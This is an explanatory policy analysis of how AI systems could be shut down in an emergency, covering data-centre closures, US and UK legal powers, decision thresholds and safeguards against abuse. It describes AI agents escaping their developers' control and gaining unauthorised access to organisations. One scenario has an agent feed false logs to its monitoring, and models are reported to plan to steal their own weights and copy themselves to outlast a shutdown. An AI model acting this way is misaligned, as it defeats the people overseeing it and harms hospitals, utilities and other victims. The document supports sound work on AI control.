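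| An AI has already spread worldwide | Stops only the copies that the developer runs | Leaves the AI with less computing power | Slows it, if anyone can carry out the shutdown |

### When a cooperative company runs the model

A model misbehaving inside its developer's cluster is the easiest emergency to stop. The developer knows where the machines are, controls them and can restart its work later, so it should normally stop the model itself. Isolating and then closing the data centre is a backup in case agents have taken over the developer's controls, as they partly had in the July incident. Shutting down the internet as well would not help.

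Switching off the cluster does not remove what its agents have already put on other computers. TechRadar reports that researchers blamed a swarm of OpenAI agents for more than 2,000 malicious packages uploaded in May 2026 to RubyGems, a public store of software for programmers. A shutdown that month would have stopped the agents from uploading more, but programmers could still have installed the existing packages until the store's managers removed them. A program that agents had planted in a power company's computers could also keep running if it needed no further instructions.

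A criminal who uses a commercial model also depends on a company that can refuse to serve them. Colgan and colleagues treat misuse separately from loss of control because misuse involves a responsible party whom officials can order to act. If the provider can identify the account the criminal is using, it can cancel that account and stop the attack with almost no harm to anyone else.

Suspending the whole model would work too, even against a criminal in another country. In June 2026 a US government order made Anthropic disable two models for everyone, and the lawyers Tumbridge and Peake wrote in *Digital explainer what is sovereign AI and what is safe AI use* that the company had become less accessible "for the world". Closing one data centre would achieve almost nothing, because other sites would take over. Whichever measure the authorities chose, the criminal might come back with a stolen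 account or an open-weight model.

### The Brown University scenario

Colgan and colleagues' main scenario involves an AI system that its developer cannot stop. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a closed model and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

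Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It starts to extract payments, presented as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it. The firm's monitoring does not detect this because the agent is feeding it false logs.

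A data-centre shutdown suits this emergency better than it suits the other five. The agent runs on particular racks, and the landlord can cut their power without understanding what they are computing. But somebody has to convince the landlord, and the firm will probably say, truthfully, that its logs look normal. If investigators can persuade the firm, it can switch off its own agent without a court order. Otherwise the landlord has to decide whether to cut off a paying tenant because of a warning from strangers, and will probably wait for an order.

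That wait could make the shutdown ineffective. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American power grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, let alone one whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Officials might get a court order, but the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by then, even if a judge signed the order within two hours.

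A copy also needs a suitable server to run on, however, and few of the hospitals and utilities that the agent has broken into would own one. The agent would probably have to rent a server, which it could do through the firm's cloud account. Cloud companies could quietly freeze that account before anyone approached the landlord, which might help the shutdown succeed more than a faster court would.

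Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately capable system because they think officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. They are probably right, but officials would still have to find the building and the correct breakers.

After a successful shutdown, the victims would still have to find and cancel the credentials the agent had created. They would have weeks to do this if no copy of the agent was still using them.

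### An attack from abroad

In 2026 a rogue OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website and gained access to private data, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The Australian government said it was not aware of any access to personal medical records. If the agent was running on OpenAI's machines in another country, as seems likely, no legal power over Australian data centres could have stopped it.

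If an AI agent attacks a country from a data centre abroad, the country depends on the foreign developer to withdraw the model or the foreign government to order the site to close, and whichever acts must first agree that there is an emergency. The country under attack can block the addresses that the attack comes from, though the agent may find other routes. Cutting every international link would keep out more of the attack, but it would also cut the country off from services it needs, and it would not stop any program already working for the agent inside the country.

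The British government's objection to a kill switch, which LBC reported in September, concerns this kind of emergency. The government argued that people could still develop or misuse models elsewhere. In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) reports that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made the point more bluntly, saying that a country with its own switch would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

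The location of the hardware supports the objection. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) reports the government's view that Britain cannot go on relying almost entirely on overseas data centres. The government estimates that the country will need 6 GW of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, about three times its total data-centre capacity today, most of which was not designed for AI. Smith adds that no British developer makes general-purpose models. An AI that threatened Britain would therefore probably come from abroad, and might well be running there too.

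Even so, one per cent of 2 GW could power about a thousand eight-chip servers with their cooling, which is more than enough for a dangerous system. A British switch would reach more machines if developers built the planned capacity, but long queues for grid connections may delay them. In October Microsoft withdrew from a planned £2 billion AI data centre in Essex, reportedly after a warning that it might not get enough power until the early to mid-2030s.

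Supporters reply that Britain should be able to control the sites on its own soil, whatever happens elsewhere. Lord Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it reaches critical infrastructure, according to ITPro. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, considers it a necessary safeguard but says it solves only half the problem, because foreign governments and technology companies hold "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure, so much of which depends on them. He wants procurement rules that favour British technology, which would benefit Civo. In a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that competes with American services, 74% of respondents also feared losing access to services.

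The government has since defended its own domestic measures with an argument that supporters of the kill switch could have used a month earlier. At a press conference in October, somebody asked Narayan whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States. Narayan replied that Britain had to work internationally, but that government-level measures were "an important part of the toolkit". Narayan also argued that if the British state cannot control the technologies the country depends on, neither can the people it represents, as ITPro reported.

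Another reason to have a domestic switch is that other countries may need it. If a server in Manchester were attacking hospitals in Denmark, the Danish government would want British ministers to be able to shut it down. Britain could then more easily ask for the same help in return. A set of national switches might eventually cover most of the world's data centres, though only if the United States and China took part.

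### Open-weight copies on private machines

The developer can do nothing about open-weight copies. Closing data centres would stop those on rented servers but not those in offices, universities and homes. People in thousands of other places would also be using the same model for ordinary work, so an order against every copy would affect people who had done nothing wrong. It could even deprive victims of a tool for investigating attacks. Hugging Face, for example, relied on an open-weight model to analyse the July break-in.

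Responders would have to remove the dangerous copies faster than new ones appeared. Suppose 5,000 machines are running them, and responders find and clean a fifth of the remaining machines every day.

| New copies started each day | What happens to the 5,000 copies |
|---|---|
| None | Responders remove the last one after about 39 days |
| One for every five that remain | Responders remove the last one after about 209 days |
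| One for every four that remain | The number never falls |

An internet shutdown could help a lot here, because a large model needs a fast connection to spread. In this example, stopping all copying would shorten the work from 209 days to 39. But no rich country could bear 39 days without the internet, and responders would find far fewer machines while it was off. A shutdown of a few hours makes more sense, but only at the start, when there are few copies and somebody knows roughly where they are. Blocking only the addresses or services through which the copies spread would be better still, if responders could identify them.

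Some copies would be more dangerous than others. A home computer can run only a fairly small model, or a larger one slowly, so the most capable copies would tend to be on company and university servers. Cleaning those servers first would reduce the danger much faster than it reduced the number of copies.

### An AI that has already spread worldwide

If an AI is already running on many kinds of machine in many countries, any shutdown will miss some of it. Vermeer doubts that even a global internet shutdown would be fully effective. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". For the second kind, it recommends investing immediately in resilience, which means leaving an AI as few ways to attack as possible.

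*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a role-playing exercise in Washington in which AI experts, former officials and others played through AI 2027, a published scenario of very fast AI progress. When the AI visibly went rogue, the players unplugged all the servers internationally. By the time they finished, a few months later, the AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed afterwards that a superintelligence in that position would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and expand its power again.

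The players were judging a system that does not exist, so their conclusion is weak evidence about how such a crisis would end. The delay is more worrying, because they had a very clear warning and agreed to act on it, but still expected that locking everything down would take months.

Closing data centres would still weaken such an AI. If each server can run 50 agents, an AI with a thousand servers can run 50,000, while one limited to ten desktop computers might run only a handful, and slowly. That could give people time to search for the remaining copies. The benefit lasts only while the data centres stay closed or somebody checks everything that runs in them, and the AI may need only one unguarded site to recover. The argument for broad measures is strongest in this case because a narrow cut-off cannot stop the AI completely, but broad measures may not either.

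### What RAND's players recommended

In RAND's 2025 exercises, Smith and colleagues put players in a similar position. By the time the players learned that AI agents were behind the cyberattack, the agents had spread around the world and started taking control of factories. Many players said that an effective response might then be "nearly impossible". The scenario started too late to test whether closing a data centre earlier would have stopped the agents from getting that far.

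The players most wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks.

They therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible:

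- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications;
- isolating data centres that might be compromised;
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

The second step is a reason to prepare narrow cut-offs, since the players would have used one before they knew what they were fighting. But they would still have needed to know which data centres to isolate.

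Once they knew the attackers were AI agents, the players considered counterattacks, from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks, so officials would need a separate, trusted way to communicate. All four groups wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

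Most of the 50 players were analysts. The other 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of them were in the same group. The agreement among all four groups is still some evidence that the recommendations did not depend on one profession's habits.

### Disconnecting the likely victims

The players also asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug before the attackers reached it. They had none, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors instead. These are whole industries, such as energy and water, and are too broad to show which pumping station is most at risk.

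Defenders can disconnect the systems an attacker could use to hurt people. A water company's engineers, for example, use a control system to open valves and run pumps, often from a distance. If the company disconnects that system from the internet and from its own office network, the pumps can keep running on their local settings while staff read gauges and turn valves by hand. This works wherever the attacker is and however many copies of it exist, so it is most useful against attacks from abroad, open-weight copies and an AI that has spread worldwide, when there is no single data centre to close.

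Manual control has worked after cyberattacks by people. In December 2015 hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Recovering from a larger attack this way would take more trained people than most companies have, and some modern equipment no longer has manual controls.

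Disconnecting can also do harm. In May 2021 criminals infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company stopped the pipeline as a precaution. It stayed closed for five days, and thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel, although the attack had not reached the pipeline's controls. If every utility in a country did the same at the first warning, the harm could approach that of an internet shutdown. Banks and hospitals would suffer most, because much of their work is exchanging information with others.

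A company can reduce that harm by cutting only the links to its control systems. TechRadar recommends a narrower method, in which organisations know exactly which credentials and network paths an agent could use and can withdraw access to one system without affecting the others. Both methods have to be used early, because disconnecting a control system may not stop a program the agents have already planted there from opening a valve.

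Britain has concentrated on making its systems harder to break into. Narayan announced in October that the government would urgently use advanced AI to find weaknesses in its own systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A central monitoring service had already helped cut the average time for fixing a known weakness from 50 days to eight, but that is still longer than the roughly three days the agents needed on Hugging Face's servers in July. Narayan also asked three public bodies, including the AI Security Institute, to develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents.

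A water company can disconnect its pumps without waiting for a court, a landlord or a foreign government. But it has to decide while the pumps are still working normally, and if the warning is false, it will have paid staff to turn valves by hand unnecessarily.

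## Who could order a shutdown, and how the power could fail or be misused

A government that wants to shut down a data centre it doesn't own has to persuade the owner or use a law that compels the owner to comply. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain has such a law for AI emergencies, so to compel an owner, officials would have to rely on a law passed for another purpose.

### What American officials could use today

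The quickest way to shut down a site is for its operator to do so voluntarily, which needs no new law. An operator can stop its own machines at any time, and its contracts usually let it suspend a customer who attacks other networks from the building. Cloud providers routinely suspend spammers this way. An official with good evidence who knows whom to call might get a site closed within the hour. But an operator who cuts off an innocent tenant may owe damages, and waiting for a court order would almost certainly avoid that liability, so a cautious company lawyer would advise waiting.

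If the companies refuse, officials have no quick and lawful way to cut the power, as Colgan and colleagues pointed out. This is largely because existing emergency powers are nearly always meant to keep electricity flowing and factories working.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order temporary connections of power plants and transmission lines during a war or an emergency (Klass and Owen, *The President and the Power Grid*, 2026). The department's rules define an emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity, but an AI emergency would probably not involve a shortage. Officials would want to cut off one customer's power.

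The courts have also become stricter about this section. Since May 2025 the department has issued more than 40 orders and extensions under it to stop power plants from retiring, but a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, has now struck down the order that kept a Michigan coal plant open. According to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), the court treated the section as a last resort for immediate threats to the grid's reliability. Using it to cut off an AI's power would stretch it further than the Michigan order did.

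So far, federal orders aimed at data centres have only moved them to backup power, as in the winter storm of early 2026. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports another such order, from October.

Congress added another power in 2015, for attacks on the grid itself. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order measures to protect or restore the grid for 15 days at a time. An AI hacking substations might well qualify as such an emergency, but one attacking hospitals probably would not. It is also unclear whether the secretary could order a data centre to stop computing, since the law is about the reliability of the grid.

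The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that Congress designed the act's main powers for steel mills and tank factories, and that they are a poor fit for a dispute about AI safeguards. They fit a shutdown even less well, because they are usually used to obtain goods and services. War on the Rocks' *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* describes two determinations that President Trump made under the act in April 2026 to get more grid and energy infrastructure built. Congress had last extended the act to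 September 2026, so using it after that would require another renewal.

The remaining option is the courts. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Microsoft used such an order in March 2011, when US marshals accompanied its staff to hosting companies in seven American cities and seized the servers that controlled Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Microsoft had filed its sealed lawsuit about five weeks earlier, and some of that time went into making sure that every site went down at once. Lawyers trying to shut down an AI with several copies would also have to plan for this.

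### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

Using export law, the government stopped two AI models much faster than that. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. By that night the company had withdrawn both models. Export rules let the department tell a single company by letter, without public notice or consultation, that a particular export now needs a licence. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the action against Anthropic the first time officials had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

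The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found one. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the treasury secretary, and the order followed a 24-hour scramble. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

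The letter's legal basis was weak. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the technology is a considerable stretch. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but covered every foreign national. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the department itself had said, in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export.

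Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, after what Fortune (2026) describes as two weeks of work with Anthropic to bring the model into "alignment" with American interests.

The episode shows that a government can get a model switched off within hours if the developer runs it and chooses to obey. It would be a poor precedent for stopping a rogue agent in Virginia that was attacking hospitals in Ohio, because no export would be involved. The letter also covered only access to the models, so the company could have kept running them internally.

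### What British ministers have now

The best legal basis for ordering a shutdown in Britain is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make temporary regulations in an emergency. An emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare by disrupting energy, money, communications or health services, so a large AI attack could qualify. The regulations can ban activities and allow property to be confiscated, and a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for a formal meeting of the Privy Council would cause serious delay. They must be necessary and proportionate, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

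This is broad enough to close a data centre, which weakens the claim that ministers could do nothing. But no government had used Part 2 in its first two decades, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and no operator has had to prepare for an order under it. Unless officials had draft regulations ready, they would have to write them during the attack.

Other British powers fit less well. The Energy Act 1976 allows ministers to control the use of electricity, mainly when supplies are short. The government added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brings operators help in a crisis but gives nobody authority to close the centres. Ministers can restrict networks under the Communications Act, but that would leave the machines running.

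### Needless shutdowns and late ones

An official with any of these powers might mistakenly close a site over a false alarm, or wait too long for proof while a real attack does damage. Gathering more evidence reduces the risk of a needless shutdown but increases the risk of a late one.

Suppose an official has an alarm and can either act now or spend an hour checking it. All the figures here are invented. A real attack would do $200 million of damage during that hour, and the check always gives the right answer. If the attack is real, the official will end up using the measure either way, so its cost matters only if the alarm is false. Acting now is better when

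probability of a real attack × $200 million > probability of a false alarm × cost of the measure.

The official should act without waiting if the probability of a real attack is above C / (C + $200 million), where C is the cost of the measure.

| Measure | Invented cost if the alarm is false | Probability above which to act at once |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one tenant's AI racks | $2 million | 1% |
| Close a shared building for a day | $50 million | 20% |
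| Close a whole cloud region | $600 million | 75% |

If the evidence suggests a 10% chance that the attack is real, the official should stop the racks immediately and leave the building open until the check is finished. The less disruptive measure requires less certainty, as in the choice between closing a site and cutting off the internet.

The same low threshold leads to many needless stops. If the official receives 100 such alarms a year and two are real, stopping the racks every time wastes $196 million on the 98 false ones and prevents $400 million of damage. The policy saves money on these figures, but it means almost two needless stops a week. Tenants would leave, and staff who had seen dozens of false alarms might hesitate over a real one. Better detection would help more with this problem than stronger legal powers.

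The example also assumes that the check is accurate. In the Brown report's scenario, the agent feeds false logs to the firm that runs it, so the firm's check would find nothing wrong. If a deceived official lost ten hours instead of one, at the same rate of damage, the delay would cost $2 billion and the threshold for closing the building would fall from 20% to 2.4%. An official who suspects this should rely on evidence that the agent can't alter, such as the victims' records.

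### Owners who hesitate

The people best placed to shut down an AI often have the strongest reasons not to. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off their revenue. It adds that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each case, such as the AI being too incompetent to succeed. Colgan and colleagues cite legal worries as well as commercial ones.

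In the worked example, suppose the building's owner would bear the full $50 million cost of a needless closure but only $10 million of the $200 million in damage from an attack, because the victims are elsewhere. Even an owner acting in good faith would then wait until the attack was 83% likely to be real, although 20% is enough to justify closure when everyone's losses are counted.

An owner's reluctance can also be justified. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, refusing to withdraw Fable 5 was sensible, and an owner usually knows its system better than any official does. This is a reason to hear the owner's evidence during an emergency, but only a weak reason to let the owner decide alone. Owners are also less reluctant when stopping costs them little revenue. When Anthropic halted its security tests in July, it interrupted research but not sales.

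### Political abuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that officials could use a shutdown power against companies or speech they dislike. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a mandatory switch over information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused".

The June order makes this hard to dismiss. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the order was based on evidence of one potential, narrow jailbreak. Thierer's colleagues at the R Street Institute ask whether the government can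 now switch off an American lab every time somebody reports a flaw. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on Europe and the United States, the order ended up hurting the people who defend computer systems, who had been using the models.

However, the government did all this without a kill-switch law. Refusing to pass one leaves officials with vaguer powers and fewer limits. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process, and Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent statute. According to Asianet Newsable, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act also cite the June order, but as a sign of how dangerous the models had become.

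This reply works only if the new law replaces the vague powers. A president who had both could use whichever had fewer conditions, and the cyber security bill of 2010 had the same problem. A good statute would therefore bar officials from using export rules to withdraw a model in a domestic emergency.

The power to close a whole data centre could also be abused, because a newspaper or an opposition party may keep its servers there. A minister would be much less able to silence someone, by accident or on purpose, if the order covered only named racks.

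### A switch that attackers could seize

Reason reports that people opposed the 2010 proposal partly because it might create a single point of failure. The researchers who suggested remotely licensed chips in 2024 gave a similar warning about their own idea, according to coverage that Slashdot quotes. The headline of a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, expresses a similar fear.

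The harm an attacker could do depends on how the switch works. Tricking the technicians in one building closes only that building, but an attacker who takes over a system that can send commands to fifty sites might close all fifty during another attack, when hospitals and banks most need them. For whole buildings, a telephoned order that people on site carry out is slower than a remote command but much harder to exploit on a large scale.

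Requiring several people to approve an order also helps, and need not cause much delay. Suppose three officials hold codes, and each has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes and a 1% chance of having had their code stolen. These figures are invented too, and they assume that the three officials' chances are independent.

| Codes needed | Chance of getting an order out in ten minutes | Chance that an attacker can forge one |
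|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two | 97% | 0.03% |
| All three | 73% | 0.0001% |

Requiring codes from two of the three officials, instead of one, makes forgery a hundred times less likely and lowers reliability by less than three percentage points. That advantage disappears if all three keep their codes on the same government phone system and an AI has broken into it.

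### A false sense of safety

Thierer also expects a mandatory switch to create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the government requires instead of competing to be safer. Thierer cites American drones as a warning, saying that years of approvals and paperwork left the market to China. That comparison fits licensing better than a kill switch, because drone operators had to get permission before they flew, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would let a company release a model first and keep a way to stop it.

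Competition also did not lead OpenAI to build an adequate stop control before its agents broke out in July. The company built one only after the incident, but no law required it to, which gives some support to Thierer's argument.

The objection is much stronger against a switch that exists only on paper. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls a legal kill switch without technical infrastructure "a declaration rather than a control". Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals neglect implementation. A minister who believes a switch works may put off other precautions, such as teaching water companies to run their pumps by hand.

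Thierer adds that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the rule could handicap American companies. Keeping a stop control ready is cheap for a company with $500 million in revenue, and most of the commercial harm would come from unpredictable orders. Writing about the June shutdown, Rasser similarly argues that each sudden loss of access pushes customers towards cheaper Chinese models.

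### Who decides, what stops and when

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) raise the most practical objection in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal site Lawfare. They argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. They also cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Officials who share that fear may order a shutdown too readily after a frightening news report.

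The proposed laws name a decision-maker, usually one senior politician, and list triggers. They are less clear about how the decision-maker, the evidence and the scope of the shutdown should fit together. A cabinet minister is a sensible choice to close a cloud region but a poor one to stop a single tenant's racks in the middle of the night. The thresholds in the worked example suggest matching authority to scope. A duty engineer could stop the racks on weak evidence, a regulator or a judge could close a building on stronger evidence, and only a minister could go further. The engineer's mistakes would do little harm, and there would be time to correct them.

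### Comparing the safeguards

Each of the usual safeguards addresses one kind of mistake, and some make the other kind worse.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Stopping more than necessary | Officials lose time arguing about which measure is enough |
| Time limits | A needless shutdown that drags on | Officials keep renewing the order |
| Court review | Unlawful or repeated use | The ruling comes after the harm |
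| Compensation | Delay by owners, and careless orders | Public money rewards a negligent company |
| Drills | A switch that doesn't work | Staff rehearse only the easy part |

Rasser's plan combines the first three. A new federal agency would match its response to the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while an acute threat could lead to an emergency order. The agency would have 72 hours for an emergency review, could then issue a temporary order, and would have to publish or file a written finding within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. This process would have suited the dispute in June, but it is too slow for an attack under way, when the order has to come before the review. The agency would also need more staff, because the federal centre that Rasser would build on has about 30.

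A time limit on an emergency order does little if officials can easily renew it. Section 202(c) allows only temporary orders, but the Department of Energy kept extending the one for the Michigan coal plant. According to Klass and Owen, the utility lost over $100 million within months, and more than a year passed before the appeals court struck the order down. A stricter rule would require each extension to have either new evidence or the consent of someone other than the official who gave the order.

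The Michigan case also shows the limits of court review, as does Legion LegalTech's. Legion told the court that losing the models was making its business less viable, but it could not sue until the damage had begun. Review after the event mostly protects companies in later cases, because officials learn from it what they may not do.

Compensation could also encourage owners to act sooner. In the worked example, if the government promised to cover 80% of the owner's costs, a needless closure and a late one would each cost the owner $10 million, so the owner would act at 50% certainty instead of 83%. The minister's department would also have to pay for careless orders. Neither the US nor Britain guarantees such compensation. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that the government owed nothing for oil depots that the army had destroyed in Manila to keep them from the Japanese, and Britain's emergency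 regulations can allow property to be taken with or without compensation. A fair scheme might pay innocent tenants first and refuse to pay a company whose own negligence let the system loose.

Drills are the only one of these safeguards that tests whether a shutdown works. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an outline that appears to date from 2023, proposes switches for companies, governments and an international group of leaders. All advanced AI services would stop for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that did not take part. The drills are modelled on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour.

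Shutting down for ten minutes a year would cost a company that earns $50 billion a year from AI only about $950,000 in sales, and much less if customers tried again later. Five minutes is more than enough time for a control like OpenAI's to work, so a company that missed the deadline would learn that its own control is too slow. Hospitals and banks would find out which of their systems depend on an AI model.

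Halting every service at once would also give criminals a known time when defenders had lost their AI tools, so it would be safer to stop companies one at a time and keep some dates secret. It would not test the harder parts of an emergency either, because companies would be switching off models they knew about. But in July, OpenAI struggled to find every version of its prototype. A better drill would hide a harmless test model in a company's systems and time how long staff took to find and stop it.

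Shutting down a data centre is harder to rehearse because restarting one can take days. Operators already cut the mains supply to new halls before tenants move in, to test the backup power. They could practise the full shutdown then, when it would disrupt almost no one, and later rehearse one hall at a time during planned maintenance.
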